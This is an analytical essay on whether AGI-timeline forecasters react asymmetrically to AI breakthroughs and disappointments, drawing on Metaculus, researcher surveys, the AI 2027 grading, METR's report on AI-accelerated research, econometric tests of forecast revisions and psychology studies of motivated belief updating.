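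Users moved their date a year and a half later over a year and a half, as forecasters would if they assumed a constant yearly chance of the question resolving and learned nothing relevant. AI improved a great deal over those eighteen months, but the question also depends on somebody testing one system on an odd collection of tasks, and better models don't make that much more likely. By October 2026 the median had jumped forward to September 2027, less than a year away.

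### Two forecasting groups and a market

Small groups with a stable membership avoid some of these difficulties. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with very good records, published AGI forecasts in 2022 and again in January 2023. 80,000 Hours puts the second forecast at about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, a considerably earlier timeline than the first. Hadshar reports the second forecast as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, for an AI that could pass a demanding Turing test against a top-5% human with experts on call. The revision came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it can't show how the group responds to disappointment. It also isn't independent of the records already described, because Lifland was one of Samotsvety's leaders.

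*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 in November 2026, cutting the time remaining from that month by about two-thirds. This is a large revision after a breakthrough, but it is weak evidence about asymmetry without an equally large disappointment to compare it with.

A prediction market could provide a continuous history of forecasts, with traders who lose something if they react slowly. The prediction site Manifold has a market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that copies the Metaculus question and its conditions. In April 2025 it showed an expected date of 2036.04, or early 2036. A copy of the page from December 2025 showed the same number, and by April 2026 it had moved only to 2036.38.

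This market can't be used to test how people responded to the events of August 2025. It had only about 23 traders, and its price was identical to two decimal places eight months later, almost certainly because nobody was trading rather than because traders' views stayed the same through GPT-5 and the new coding agents.

### Surveys of researchers

AI researchers' median forecast barely changed for years, then moved about 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. In the AI Impacts surveys, led by Katja Grace, people who have recently published AI research estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median was 2061 in the survey published in 2017, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Thousands of researchers answered the 2023 survey, which ran in the autumn after ChatGPT's release.

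Hadshar also lists two other surveys of AI experts from those quiet years, with medians of 2068 in 2018 and 2060 in 2019. Because the forecast date stayed near 2060 from 2017 to 2022, the remaining time fell from about 44 years to 38. This needn't mean much, since someone who expects AGI in 2060 usually puts little probability on the next five years. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the forecast date moved thirteen years earlier.

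These surveys drew fresh samples of researchers, so a shift in the median could partly reflect who replied. That seems unlikely to explain a thirteen-year shift, especially as most of the researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved earlier too. The larger limitation is that the 2023 survey ended more than a year before the mixed news of 2025, so it can show that researchers respond to breakthroughs but not whether they respond as readily to disappointments.

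### The same people, asked twice

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held over four months in 2022, answers depended heavily on who gave them. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI or other risks. They worked in teams, explained their answers in writing and could win prizes for good explanations.

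One question asked when an "advanced AI" would meet most of Metaculus's conditions for general AI, with the robot requirement replaced by learning *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the experts' was 2046, though only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered. On the day the two groups finished, Metaculus users expected the harder version with the robot by 2040 and weakly general AI by 2028. Replacing those users with the superforecasters would have moved Metaculus's median at least twenty years later, even without a disappointment in AI progress.

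Wording matters nearly as much. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or have an equally profound effect on the world. Their answers were not very consistent even within the questionnaire. About 26% thought AGI by 2070 was at least 50% likely, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072), a difference that the extra two years can hardly explain.

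The institute's spring 2026 survey is therefore weak evidence of how forecasters revise their timelines. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the tournament, and experts gave 2050, four years later. But the two exercises used different definitions and panels, and the 2026 medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance.

One comparison in the 2026 survey doesn't have these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The panel had answered the same question in summer 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

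These average changes are small, and individual participants moved in both directions. About 74% ended within one point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point. A sizeable minority expected less from AI after nine months that included the coding agents of early 2026, so the rise in the panel's average did not reflect excitement shared by all its members.

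The question is about impact rather than dates, so someone could raise their answer without expecting AGI any sooner. The panel first answered between June and August 2025, mostly before or just after GPT-5 came out, and again in April and May 2026. The figures would therefore also miss anyone who lost confidence in the autumn and regained it in the spring.

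## Were revisions in proportion to the surprise?

A forecaster who moves her timeline three years later may be overreacting to a slightly slow year or underreacting to a terrible one. To tell which, we need to know what she expected beforehand. We have good records for 2025 because *AI 2027* made dated predictions and hundreds of people answered a survey about the coming year. The main breakthrough of 2026 was METR's November report on Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project already had a model that gave a probability for what METR found.

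### How far behind the scenario was AI?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* that had come due. They expressed each result as a percentage of the predicted pace, so 50% means that AI progressed half as fast as predicted. They averaged these percentages within categories, such as computing power, and then averaged the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%.

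The grade is better if each prediction counts equally, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average categories because they are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much there will be. That seems sensible, but the choice greatly affects the size of the disappointment.

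Some of the shortfall was real. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, although its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

Two of the other low grades are harder to interpret:

- **Coding uplift.** When the group wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, so the group's estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was about where it had thought uplift already stood at the start of the year. The AI Futures Project told a reader that uplift had still improved significantly during 2025, but from a lower starting point.
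- **Time horizons.** The group had published a graph with a wrongly drawn curve. Time horizons at an 80% success rate grew at 66% of the pace on that curve, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's speed.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written about six months after the scenario came out, was more favorable. It put AI roughly one month behind, which would be about 83% of the scenario's pace.

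### What the authors had expected

The scenario was faster than its authors thought likely. *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post that announced it, suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for rapid AI self-improvement was 2028, a year later than in the scenario, and most of his co-authors had even later medians.

A pace of 65% was almost exactly what Kokotajlo's median implied. The scenario reached full automation of coding at the start of 2027, about 1.75 years after publication. His median was a year later, or 2.75 years after publication, which implies a pace of 64% (1.75 divided by 2.75). Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, which implies only about a third of the scenario's pace. AI in 2025 progressed almost twice as fast as that.

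This calculation assumes that both men expected AI to progress more slowly than the scenario from the start. They could instead have expected it to match the scenario until 2027 and then run into obstacles. A slow 2025 would then have surprised them. Neither man published a probability that AI would fall as far behind the scenario as it did. But the 65% grade alone doesn't show that progress in 2025 was slower than they had expected.

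### What other people had predicted

The publication AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. On benchmarks, their median forecasts were mostly accurate or too low. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain they expected.

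| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

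The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI presented while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so some respondents forecast from a much lower starting point than others. The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, but probably partly by luck.

The biggest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

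Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. She registered her predictions on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. When she scored them a year later, she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and far too pessimistic about revenue, for which she had predicted $17 billion. She pointed out that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be.

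Predictions that people volunteered in public did much worse. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025, and nine expected too much of AI. One person predicted that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but the best score Taylor found was about 37%. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Taylor notes that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive. Her collection is therefore good evidence of what people claimed on social media, but not of what a typical forecaster believed.

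### Was 2025 really a disappointment?

The results shouldn't have disappointed the typical survey participant. Only the SWE-bench Verified score was clearly below the median forecast, and Epoch AI didn't think forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of it. The results did disappoint people with higher hopes, such as Greenblatt. But in 2025 many other forecasters also revised their AGI timelines later, and the Metaculus median moved later too.

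One explanation is that expectations rose after people had answered the survey. After OpenAI announced o3, the Metaculus median became 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, but by August it was later than it had been in December. Someone who became much more hopeful in January could have been disappointed by 2025 even if progress matched their December forecasts.

Forecasters were also reacting to evidence that the benchmarks didn't cover. METR's study of programmers suggested that high scores weren't translating into faster work, and skill at mathematics and code wasn't carrying over to messier tasks. The survey had no question about either, so we can't measure how surprising they were. It did include a question about revenue, one measure of usefulness, and revenue was almost twice the median forecast.

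In 2025, many forecasters gave more weight to the study of programmers than to revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the usual charge that they pay attention only to good news. In their defence, nobody knew the final revenue figures until the year was over, and revenue can grow quickly without AI getting much closer to replacing researchers.

The survey also gives little reason to trust one group's interpretation of the year over the other's. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

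### How surprising was METR's report?

METR's published case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR estimated the pace at about twice the earlier one, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

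The estimate depends on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence Anthropic redacted, and even METR's staff, who saw it, thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

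METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which fits the AI Futures Project's reading that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

If METR's figure for all companies is the better guide, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. That would have been far less surprising. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

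Mowshowitz himself made only minor changes to his timeline, because he had already made major ones. He pointed out that an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic's public risk report in August had also described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

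The 4% figure is therefore a fair measure of how unexpected the report was under the group's model, but it was that unexpected partly because the model gave too little weight to Anthropic's statements. A forecaster who had taken those statements more seriously would have been less surprised and would have had less to revise in November.

### The two revisions side by side

The clearest comparison uses Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2027. In April 2025 his median was 2028 and his most likely year was 2027, so this probability must have been somewhat below 50%. A year later, after he had started moving his forecast earlier again, it was 25%, so in January 2026 it was almost certainly lower than that. If he started at 40%, he had at least halved his odds by January 2026, in response to a year that went about as his median implied.

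In November 2026, his model gave the event less than a 4% chance, and he multiplied his odds by between 1.8 and 6.

| | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | AI at about 65% of the scenario's pace | AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 times |
| How likely it had seemed | Close to what his median implied | Less than 4% |
| Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | About 40% to less than 25% | 23% to between 35% and 65% |
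| Effect on his odds | At least halved | Multiplied by 1.8 to 6 |

On these figures, and contrary to the charge, Kokotajlo responded at least as strongly to disappointment as to a breakthrough, relative to how surprising each was. METR's finding also bore more directly on AGI than most of what the group graded in 2025, since AI that speeds up AI research brings every later milestone closer. It would therefore have justified a larger revision than those results even if they had been equally surprising.

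However, a lot of Kokotajlo's shift toward later timelines in 2025 came from a better model and arguments from colleagues rather than from disappointing news about AI. This is even clearer for Lifland, who moved later mostly because he corrected and then replaced his model. If we count only revisions that responded to what AI did, the disappointments of 2025 moved him much less than METR's report did. But they were also much smaller surprises, so the difference doesn't show a bias.

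The group revised its dates less in November than it would have by applying its model literally. The runs that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, but the group settled on later dates. This was prudent, because a result that is very unlikely under a model is also a reason to doubt the model or the result.

A large rise after such an unlikely event doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence either. Even if Kokotajlo had been certain in August that a speed-up of this size would lead to AGI by the end of 2027, that possibility would have contributed at most four percentage points to his 23% forecast. The rest came from scenarios in which AI was speeding up research less by November but AGI still arrived in time.

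### Did the later regrading show an overreaction?

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the grade, estimating that AI was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo used about 75%. If the February grade was too low, forecasters may have pushed their timelines back too far in 2025.

But the two grades cover different predictions. In August the group dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been far off. It also began to grade uplift from public and internal models separately. Some of the improvement may come from these changes.

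Much of the rest probably comes from faster progress in 2026. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would have covered about six months of the story in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 80%, it would have covered about thirteen months of the story in the sixteen months to August 2026. AI would therefore have covered seven months of the story in the first seven months of 2026, matching the full pace of *AI 2027*. This calculation is rough. With an August grade of 70%, the pace in 2026 would be about three-quarters of the scenario's, and with 90% it would be about a fifth faster than the scenario's. Still, the grade could have risen this much without any mistake about 2025.

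A revision is an overreaction if the evidence available at the time didn't justify it, whatever happened afterwards. We can check this against the February grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that a pace of 65%, after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, would lead to automated coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was later, in 2029, but he expected superintelligence about one year after that instead of two, so his superintelligence forecast was close to what the grade implied. Lifland expected automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years later, well after the dates the grade implied, so if either of them overreacted, it was Lifland.

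In August, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had set his 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder later than his old model's, because his own date now looked more accurate. But three months later he thought that an even more capable AI would probably arrive during 2027. The regrading was only mildly good news, and Kokotajlo brought his date for the Automated Coder forward by just one month because of it.

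### Statistical tests of revisions

Economists have studied similar questions for decades, because governments and banks publish forecasts of inflation and growth and then revise them. Three of their tests could in principle apply to AGI forecasts.

**Do revisions predict later revisions?** In 1987 William Nordhaus proposed that when someone forecasts the same event repeatedly, earlier revisions should not help predict later ones. The test compares each revision with the one before. A forecaster whose revisions tend to continue in the same direction is updating too slowly, and one whose revisions tend to reverse is overreacting. Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus was in effect that it would fail this test by updating too slowly.

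The test uses only the forecasts, so it works even if AGI never arrives. The forecasts have to give the probability of AGI by a fixed date, because median dates also shift as time passes.

**Do revisions predict errors?** Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko compare each revision with the error that remains after it, meaning the outcome minus the new forecast. Suppose a forecaster always leaves out a share λ of the revision that the evidence warrants. Then:

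revision made = (1 − λ) × warranted revision

revision still missing = λ × warranted revision

The error that remains is the missing part plus luck, so on average:

error = λ / (1 − λ) × revision made

If a forecaster makes only half of each warranted revision, λ is 0.5 and the coefficient is 1. A coefficient of zero means that she revises by the right amount, and a negative coefficient means that she revises too much. A group's average forecast can seem to adjust too slowly even if each member responds correctly to what they know, because news takes time to reach everyone.

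**Do forecasts move too much?** Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes. They measure movement by the sum of the squared changes and uncertainty by p × (1 − p), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. For an unbiased forecaster, the two must be equal on average:

E[sum of squared changes] = E[uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end]

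For a single revision from p to q, where q equals p on average, the expected squared change E[(q − p)²] equals E[q²] − p². The expected fall in uncertainty, p − p² − E[q] + E[q²], also equals E[q²] − p². Adding up the revisions shows that the total squared change should, on average, equal the total fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who moves more than this is overreacting to noise, and one who moves less is underreacting.

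None of these tests, as it stands, measures asymmetry, because a forecaster can overreact or underreact equally in both directions. To test whether AI forecasters respond less to disappointments than to breakthroughs, a researcher would have to run the second test separately on upward and downward revisions. A forecaster who responded fully to breakthroughs but only half as much as she should to disappointments would have a coefficient of 0 for upward revisions and 1 for downward ones. If she ignored disappointments entirely, she would have no downward revisions, and the bias would show up only as probabilities that were too high on average.

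### Trying the test on Greenblatt

Greenblatt's forecasts are among the few suitable for this comparison, because he gave three probabilities for almost the same event. He lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by about the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% in August 2025, then raised it to 26% in early 2026.

The squared changes are 0.10² and 0.11², which add up to 0.0221. His uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. His excess movement is the sum of the squared changes minus the reduction in uncertainty. Because his uncertainty rose by 0.0049, that amount is added, giving 0.027. Taken at face value, this suggests that he overreacted.

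An unbiased forecaster could easily have produced this result. Suppose that each of Greenblatt's two revisions was equally likely to have gone up or down by the same number of points. There are four possible paths:

| Path | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% → 15% → 26% (actual) | 0.022 | −0.005 | 0.027 |
| 25% → 15% → 4% | 0.022 | 0.149 | −0.127 |
| 25% → 35% → 46% | 0.022 | −0.061 | 0.083 |
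| 25% → 35% → 24% | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

The excess movement averages zero across the four paths, as the theory requires. But two of the four, including the actual one, have an excess of at least 0.027. So an unbiased forecaster would appear to overreact at least this much half the time.

Nordhaus's test has the same problem. Greenblatt's forecast fell ten points and then rose eleven, and the Metaculus forecast for 2030 rose and then fell during 2025. Both look like reversals, but each is only a single pair of revisions. No one can run the second test until there is an outcome.

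### Why more forecasters don't help much

Adding more people would help if they were reacting to different events. They mostly react to the same models and reports, and often to each other. When every pair of forecasters has the same correlation r, the information in n of them is worth this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the revisions of FutureSearch's thirteen named forecasters had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the group would give about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters, and a hundred forecasters with the same correlation would give hardly more. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but it's plausible, since everyone in the group who revised in early 2026 moved in the same direction.

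Collecting a longer record isn't practical either. Omar, for example, should raise his probability by 36 points after a breakthrough that has a 10% chance of happening each year, and lower it by 4 points in any other year. If he is biased and lowers it by only 2 points, his probability rises by an average of 1.8 points a year, but the yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Even if he could start again from 20% every year, it would take about 160 independent years for the average rise to be twice its standard error.

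A short record may not include the rare event a forecaster allowed for. A sceptic who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance each year has about a 59% chance of going five years without one. If that happens, he will seem to have lowered his forecast predictably. A forecaster who allows for a rare collapse in AI progress could seem biased in the other direction until a collapse happens.

Short-term questions are better for testing this because there are dozens of them, on things like benchmark scores and company revenues, and their outcomes are known within a year. But the AI Digest survey recorded only one forecast from each person, so it shows who was right about 2025 but not how anyone responded to news during the year. If the same people had revised their forecasts each quarter, researchers could compare their upward and downward revisions with the final results. Even then, a year of AI news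 would affect many of the questions at once, and someone who responds fairly to news about FrontierMath might still be biased about AGI.

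## Does motivated reasoning predict one-sided updating?

Forecasters' records are too short to reveal a modest bias, but psychology might still give us a reason to expect one. The usual suggestion is motivated reasoning, which means accepting a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. Applied to AGI timelines, the argument goes like this:

1. People update more on news they welcome than on equally informative news they don't.
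2. AI forecasters want AGI to come soon, or want it to come late.
3. They will therefore revise their timelines more when the news points the way they want.

Many experiments have tested the first premise, with mixed results. The second is harder to assess, because one forecaster can want two incompatible things.

### Good news about oneself

In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people how likely they were to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, participants saw how often the misfortune happens to people like them. In a second session, they estimated all 80 risks again. In the paper's illustration, someone who estimates their cancer risk at 40% and learns that the average is 30% lowers their estimate to 31%, while someone who starts at 10% and sees the same average raises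 theirs only to 14%.

Participants revised their estimates by about 0.72 points per percentage point of error when the news was good and 0.33 points when it was bad. All 19 responded more strongly to good news on this measure, although they remembered the unwelcome statistics just as well.

Economists have mostly studied feedback about ability, because they can pay people for accurate answers and calculate how much a correct reasoner would change their estimate. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) gave 656 students an IQ test and asked each how likely they were to have scored in the top half. The students then received four messages about which half they were in, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and gave a new probability after each one.

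On average, the students updated only 35% as much as Bayes' rule required, and they updated 15% more after good messages than after bad ones. A student who starts at 50% should go to 75% after a good message and 25% after a bad one. A student who made the average errors would instead go to roughly 59% or 42%. The bias toward good news was therefore a much smaller mistake than underreacting to all news. But it still left students who received two good and two bad messages, which should cancel out, more confident than they began.

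Both errors shrank when students estimated the performance of a "robot" instead of their own, which suggests pride partly caused them. About a tenth of the students were willing to pay to avoid learning their real result.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback on their intelligence and beauty. After good news, participants roughly followed Bayes' rule. After bad news, they responded erratically, took little account of the strength of the evidence, and became reluctant to learn more. This pattern did not appear in a neutral comparison task. The asymmetry in updating appeared for beauty but not for intelligence.

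### Is the effect a statistical illusion?

In the experiments on misfortunes, people learn the average risk but estimate their own, so a sensible revision can look biased. Suppose a healthy woman puts her own risk of a disease at 20% and the average at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The original scoring method classifies this as bad news because 30% is higher than her 20%. But she has learned that the disease is rarer than she thought. If she keeps the same ratio between her odds and the average odds, she should lower her own estimate to about 14%, which would be recorded as a refusal to accept bad news.

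In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), Shah, Harris and colleagues argued that statistical problems could account for the whole effect. They compared people's revisions with what Bayes' rule required in five experiments and found no optimistic bias. They also warned that every available method of analysis, including their own, had important weaknesses. Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that the critics' methods were flawed and that the bias still appeared in three further tests.

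The dispute then moved to events that people neither want nor fear, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. Wishful thinking can't affect people's estimates of these events, so any asymmetry must come from the method. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, found an apparent bias for neutral events in three experiments with 300 people in total. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, objected that this total left out a fourth experiment with 200 people. When they added it, three of the four methods they checked no longer showed a statistically significant bias.

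The three results in that reply are weak evidence that the bias had gone, because their p-values were 0.06 or 0.07, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. Garrett and Sharot also ran a new experiment with 100 people. The standard methods showed no bias, one other method showed the bias that Burton and colleagues had reported, and two showed the opposite. This fits Burton and colleagues' complaint that the answer depends too much on how researchers analyse the data.

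The effect has survived some careful tests, though. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, compared people's revisions with those of a simulated Bayesian reasoner, and only the people favoured good news. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), including Punit Shah, who led the 2016 critique, found the bias in healthy people's beliefs about misfortunes but not in those of people with depression. Their results for pleasant events, reported in the same paper, *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, were inconclusive. People probably do favour good news about their own risk of misfortune, but the original experiment is not a reliable measure of how much.

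### Good news about the world

The bias is much harder to find when the news is about something other than oneself, and the date of AGI is not a fact about a forecaster's health or intelligence. Garrett and Sharot themselves found this in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (2014). Their participants favoured good news about their own risks, but when they estimated how common a misfortune was in the population, their prior beliefs could explain the difference in how they responded to good and bad news.

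*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2024) comes closest to an AGI forecaster's situation. More than 1,500 people received news about topics such as infant mortality, cancer survival and other people's happiness. Almost everyone would like good news on these topics to be true, but the participants didn't trust it more than bad news. The study was large enough to make this a precise estimate of no effect.

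A financial stake doesn't reliably produce the bias either. In *Belief updating* (Barron, 2020), participants knew the starting odds of two possibilities and received evidence by drawing coloured balls. For some of them, one possibility paid more than the other. They didn't favour evidence for the better-paying one, and Barron found no sizeable groups of optimists and pessimists whose biases might have cancelled out. The stakes were only about £10, so the result may not carry over to an employee whose shares in an AI company are worth millions.

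Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, used larger prizes of $80 and a wider range of questions. The 326 participants received hints about two dice rolls, some historical temperatures and their own or another person's performance in a quiz. They gave more weight to hints that something was false than to hints that it was true, even when they had no reason to care about the answer. The same asymmetry appeared for dice as for quiz performance. If Coutts had compared only people's judgements of themselves with their judgements of others, pride would have seemed to be the cause. The "robot" comparison by Mobius and colleagues could be misleading for the same reason.

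Coutts also found that the asymmetry was stronger in people who had received more negative hints. If forecasters do the same, a run of disappointments will make them respond more strongly to the next one. Even if nobody wanted AGI to be early or late, timelines could then swing too far in both directions, as Rob Wiblin thought they had in 2025 and early 2026.

Barron counted the economics experiments that allow a comparison, including his own. Three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news, and five found neither. He couldn't explain the differing results by how the experiments presented information or whether participants had to form their own starting beliefs. Psychology experiments have found a stronger response to good news much more consistently, but most of them are the experiments on personal misfortunes whose methods Shah and colleagues criticised.

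People generally weigh evidence about the world even-handedly, but politics seems to be an exception. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) asked people for their median estimates of politically sensitive quantities. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that the real figure was higher or lower. Because a median estimate implies that both are equally likely, neither message should have changed how much people trusted the source. But they trusted sources more when the message suited their politics, on subjects including crime, immigration and climate change.

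AGI timelines may be becoming more like these subjects. Toby Ord has complained that people pick a side between short and long timelines and gloat when the latest evidence favours it. To the extent that people now use timelines to show which group they belong to, Thaler's result about politics is a better guide than the result about infant mortality.

The long wait for an answer could also make AGI forecasts more vulnerable to bias than predictions about next year's benchmarks. Drobner, in *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, describes an experiment in which people updated optimistically about their own rank when they didn't expect to learn it soon, but neutrally when they knew they would. A forecaster could therefore update neutrally about a benchmark score due in December and still give too much weight to welcome news about AGI in 2035.

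### Who wants which news?

Even if the first premise were secure, we couldn't use it to predict the direction of a forecaster's bias without knowing what that forecaster wants, because the same news can be good for someone's life but bad for their reputation.

| Forecaster | News they might welcome for its effects | News that would prove them right |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of or investor in an AI company who has predicted early AGI | Breakthroughs, especially by their own company | Breakthroughs |
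| Safety researcher who fears AGI and has predicted it soon | Disappointments, because they leave more time to prepare | Breakthroughs |
| Well-known sceptic who thinks AGI would be beneficial | Breakthroughs | Disappointments |

The first row is the only one in which both wishes favour earlier dates, and even there they don't always. A rival company's breakthrough makes early AGI more likely but could reduce the value of an investor's shares. An employee might enjoy working on the most important technology of the age but also worry about losing their job to it.

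Safety researchers have more mixed motives. Someone who thinks AGI might kill them is roughly like a participant estimating their own risk of cancer, so motivated reasoning should make them too ready to believe that progress has stalled. But their work becomes more important, and perhaps better funded, if AGI is close. They may also want to be proved right after years of telling doubtful friends that it was close.

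Motivated reasoning could have biased Daniel Kokotajlo in either direction when he moved his timeline later in 2025. We would expect him to have pushed it back too far if he favours news that suggests the world is safer, and not far enough if he favours news that vindicates him. A critic who doesn't commit to one of these motives in advance can explain any revision Kokotajlo makes.

If a motive biases how forecasters update, the experiments give some reason to think it is the wish to be right, since self-image has produced the bias more often than money or concern for the world has. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* reports a more direct test, in which experimenters changed how much an IQ test seemed to reveal about the people taking it. Participants updated more optimistically when the test seemed to matter more. This result may not carry over from intelligence to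 predictions, because a forecaster may take as much pride in admitting mistakes as in avoiding them.

If the wish to be right dominates, people known for short timelines will give more weight to breakthroughs, and sceptics will give more weight to disappointments. A year of mixed evidence should then push the two camps apart, just as two good and two bad messages left the students more confident. Forecasters as a whole would be biased towards earlier dates only if people with short timelines outnumbered the sceptics or were more biased than them.

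Pride could also distort forecasts in ways that have little to do with direction. The IQ experiment suggests that a forecaster who identifies closely with a date will mainly revise it too little, whatever the news. Others may avoid evidence they expect to dislike, as some of the students did. For example, a sceptic might never try the new models, and so never see a breakthrough they would have to dismiss.

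### Selection into the field

Most people who work on AI safety could expect AGI soon even if none of them reasoned badly, because people who expect it soon have more reason to take the job. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 expect AGI within ten years. If 30% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 join the field, it will have 100 members, 60 of whom expect AGI within ten years. An outsider who saw that 60% of specialists held this view, compared with 20% of the original group, might suspect wishful thinking.

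Lopsided beliefs aren't enough to show that people update in a lopsided way. Mobius and colleagues describe a similar puzzle about drivers, using a survey in which 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Suppose that half of all drivers are unsafe, and that half of those have had an accident while no safe driver has. Three-quarters of drivers will then have a clean record, and each of them can correctly conclude that they are probably safe.

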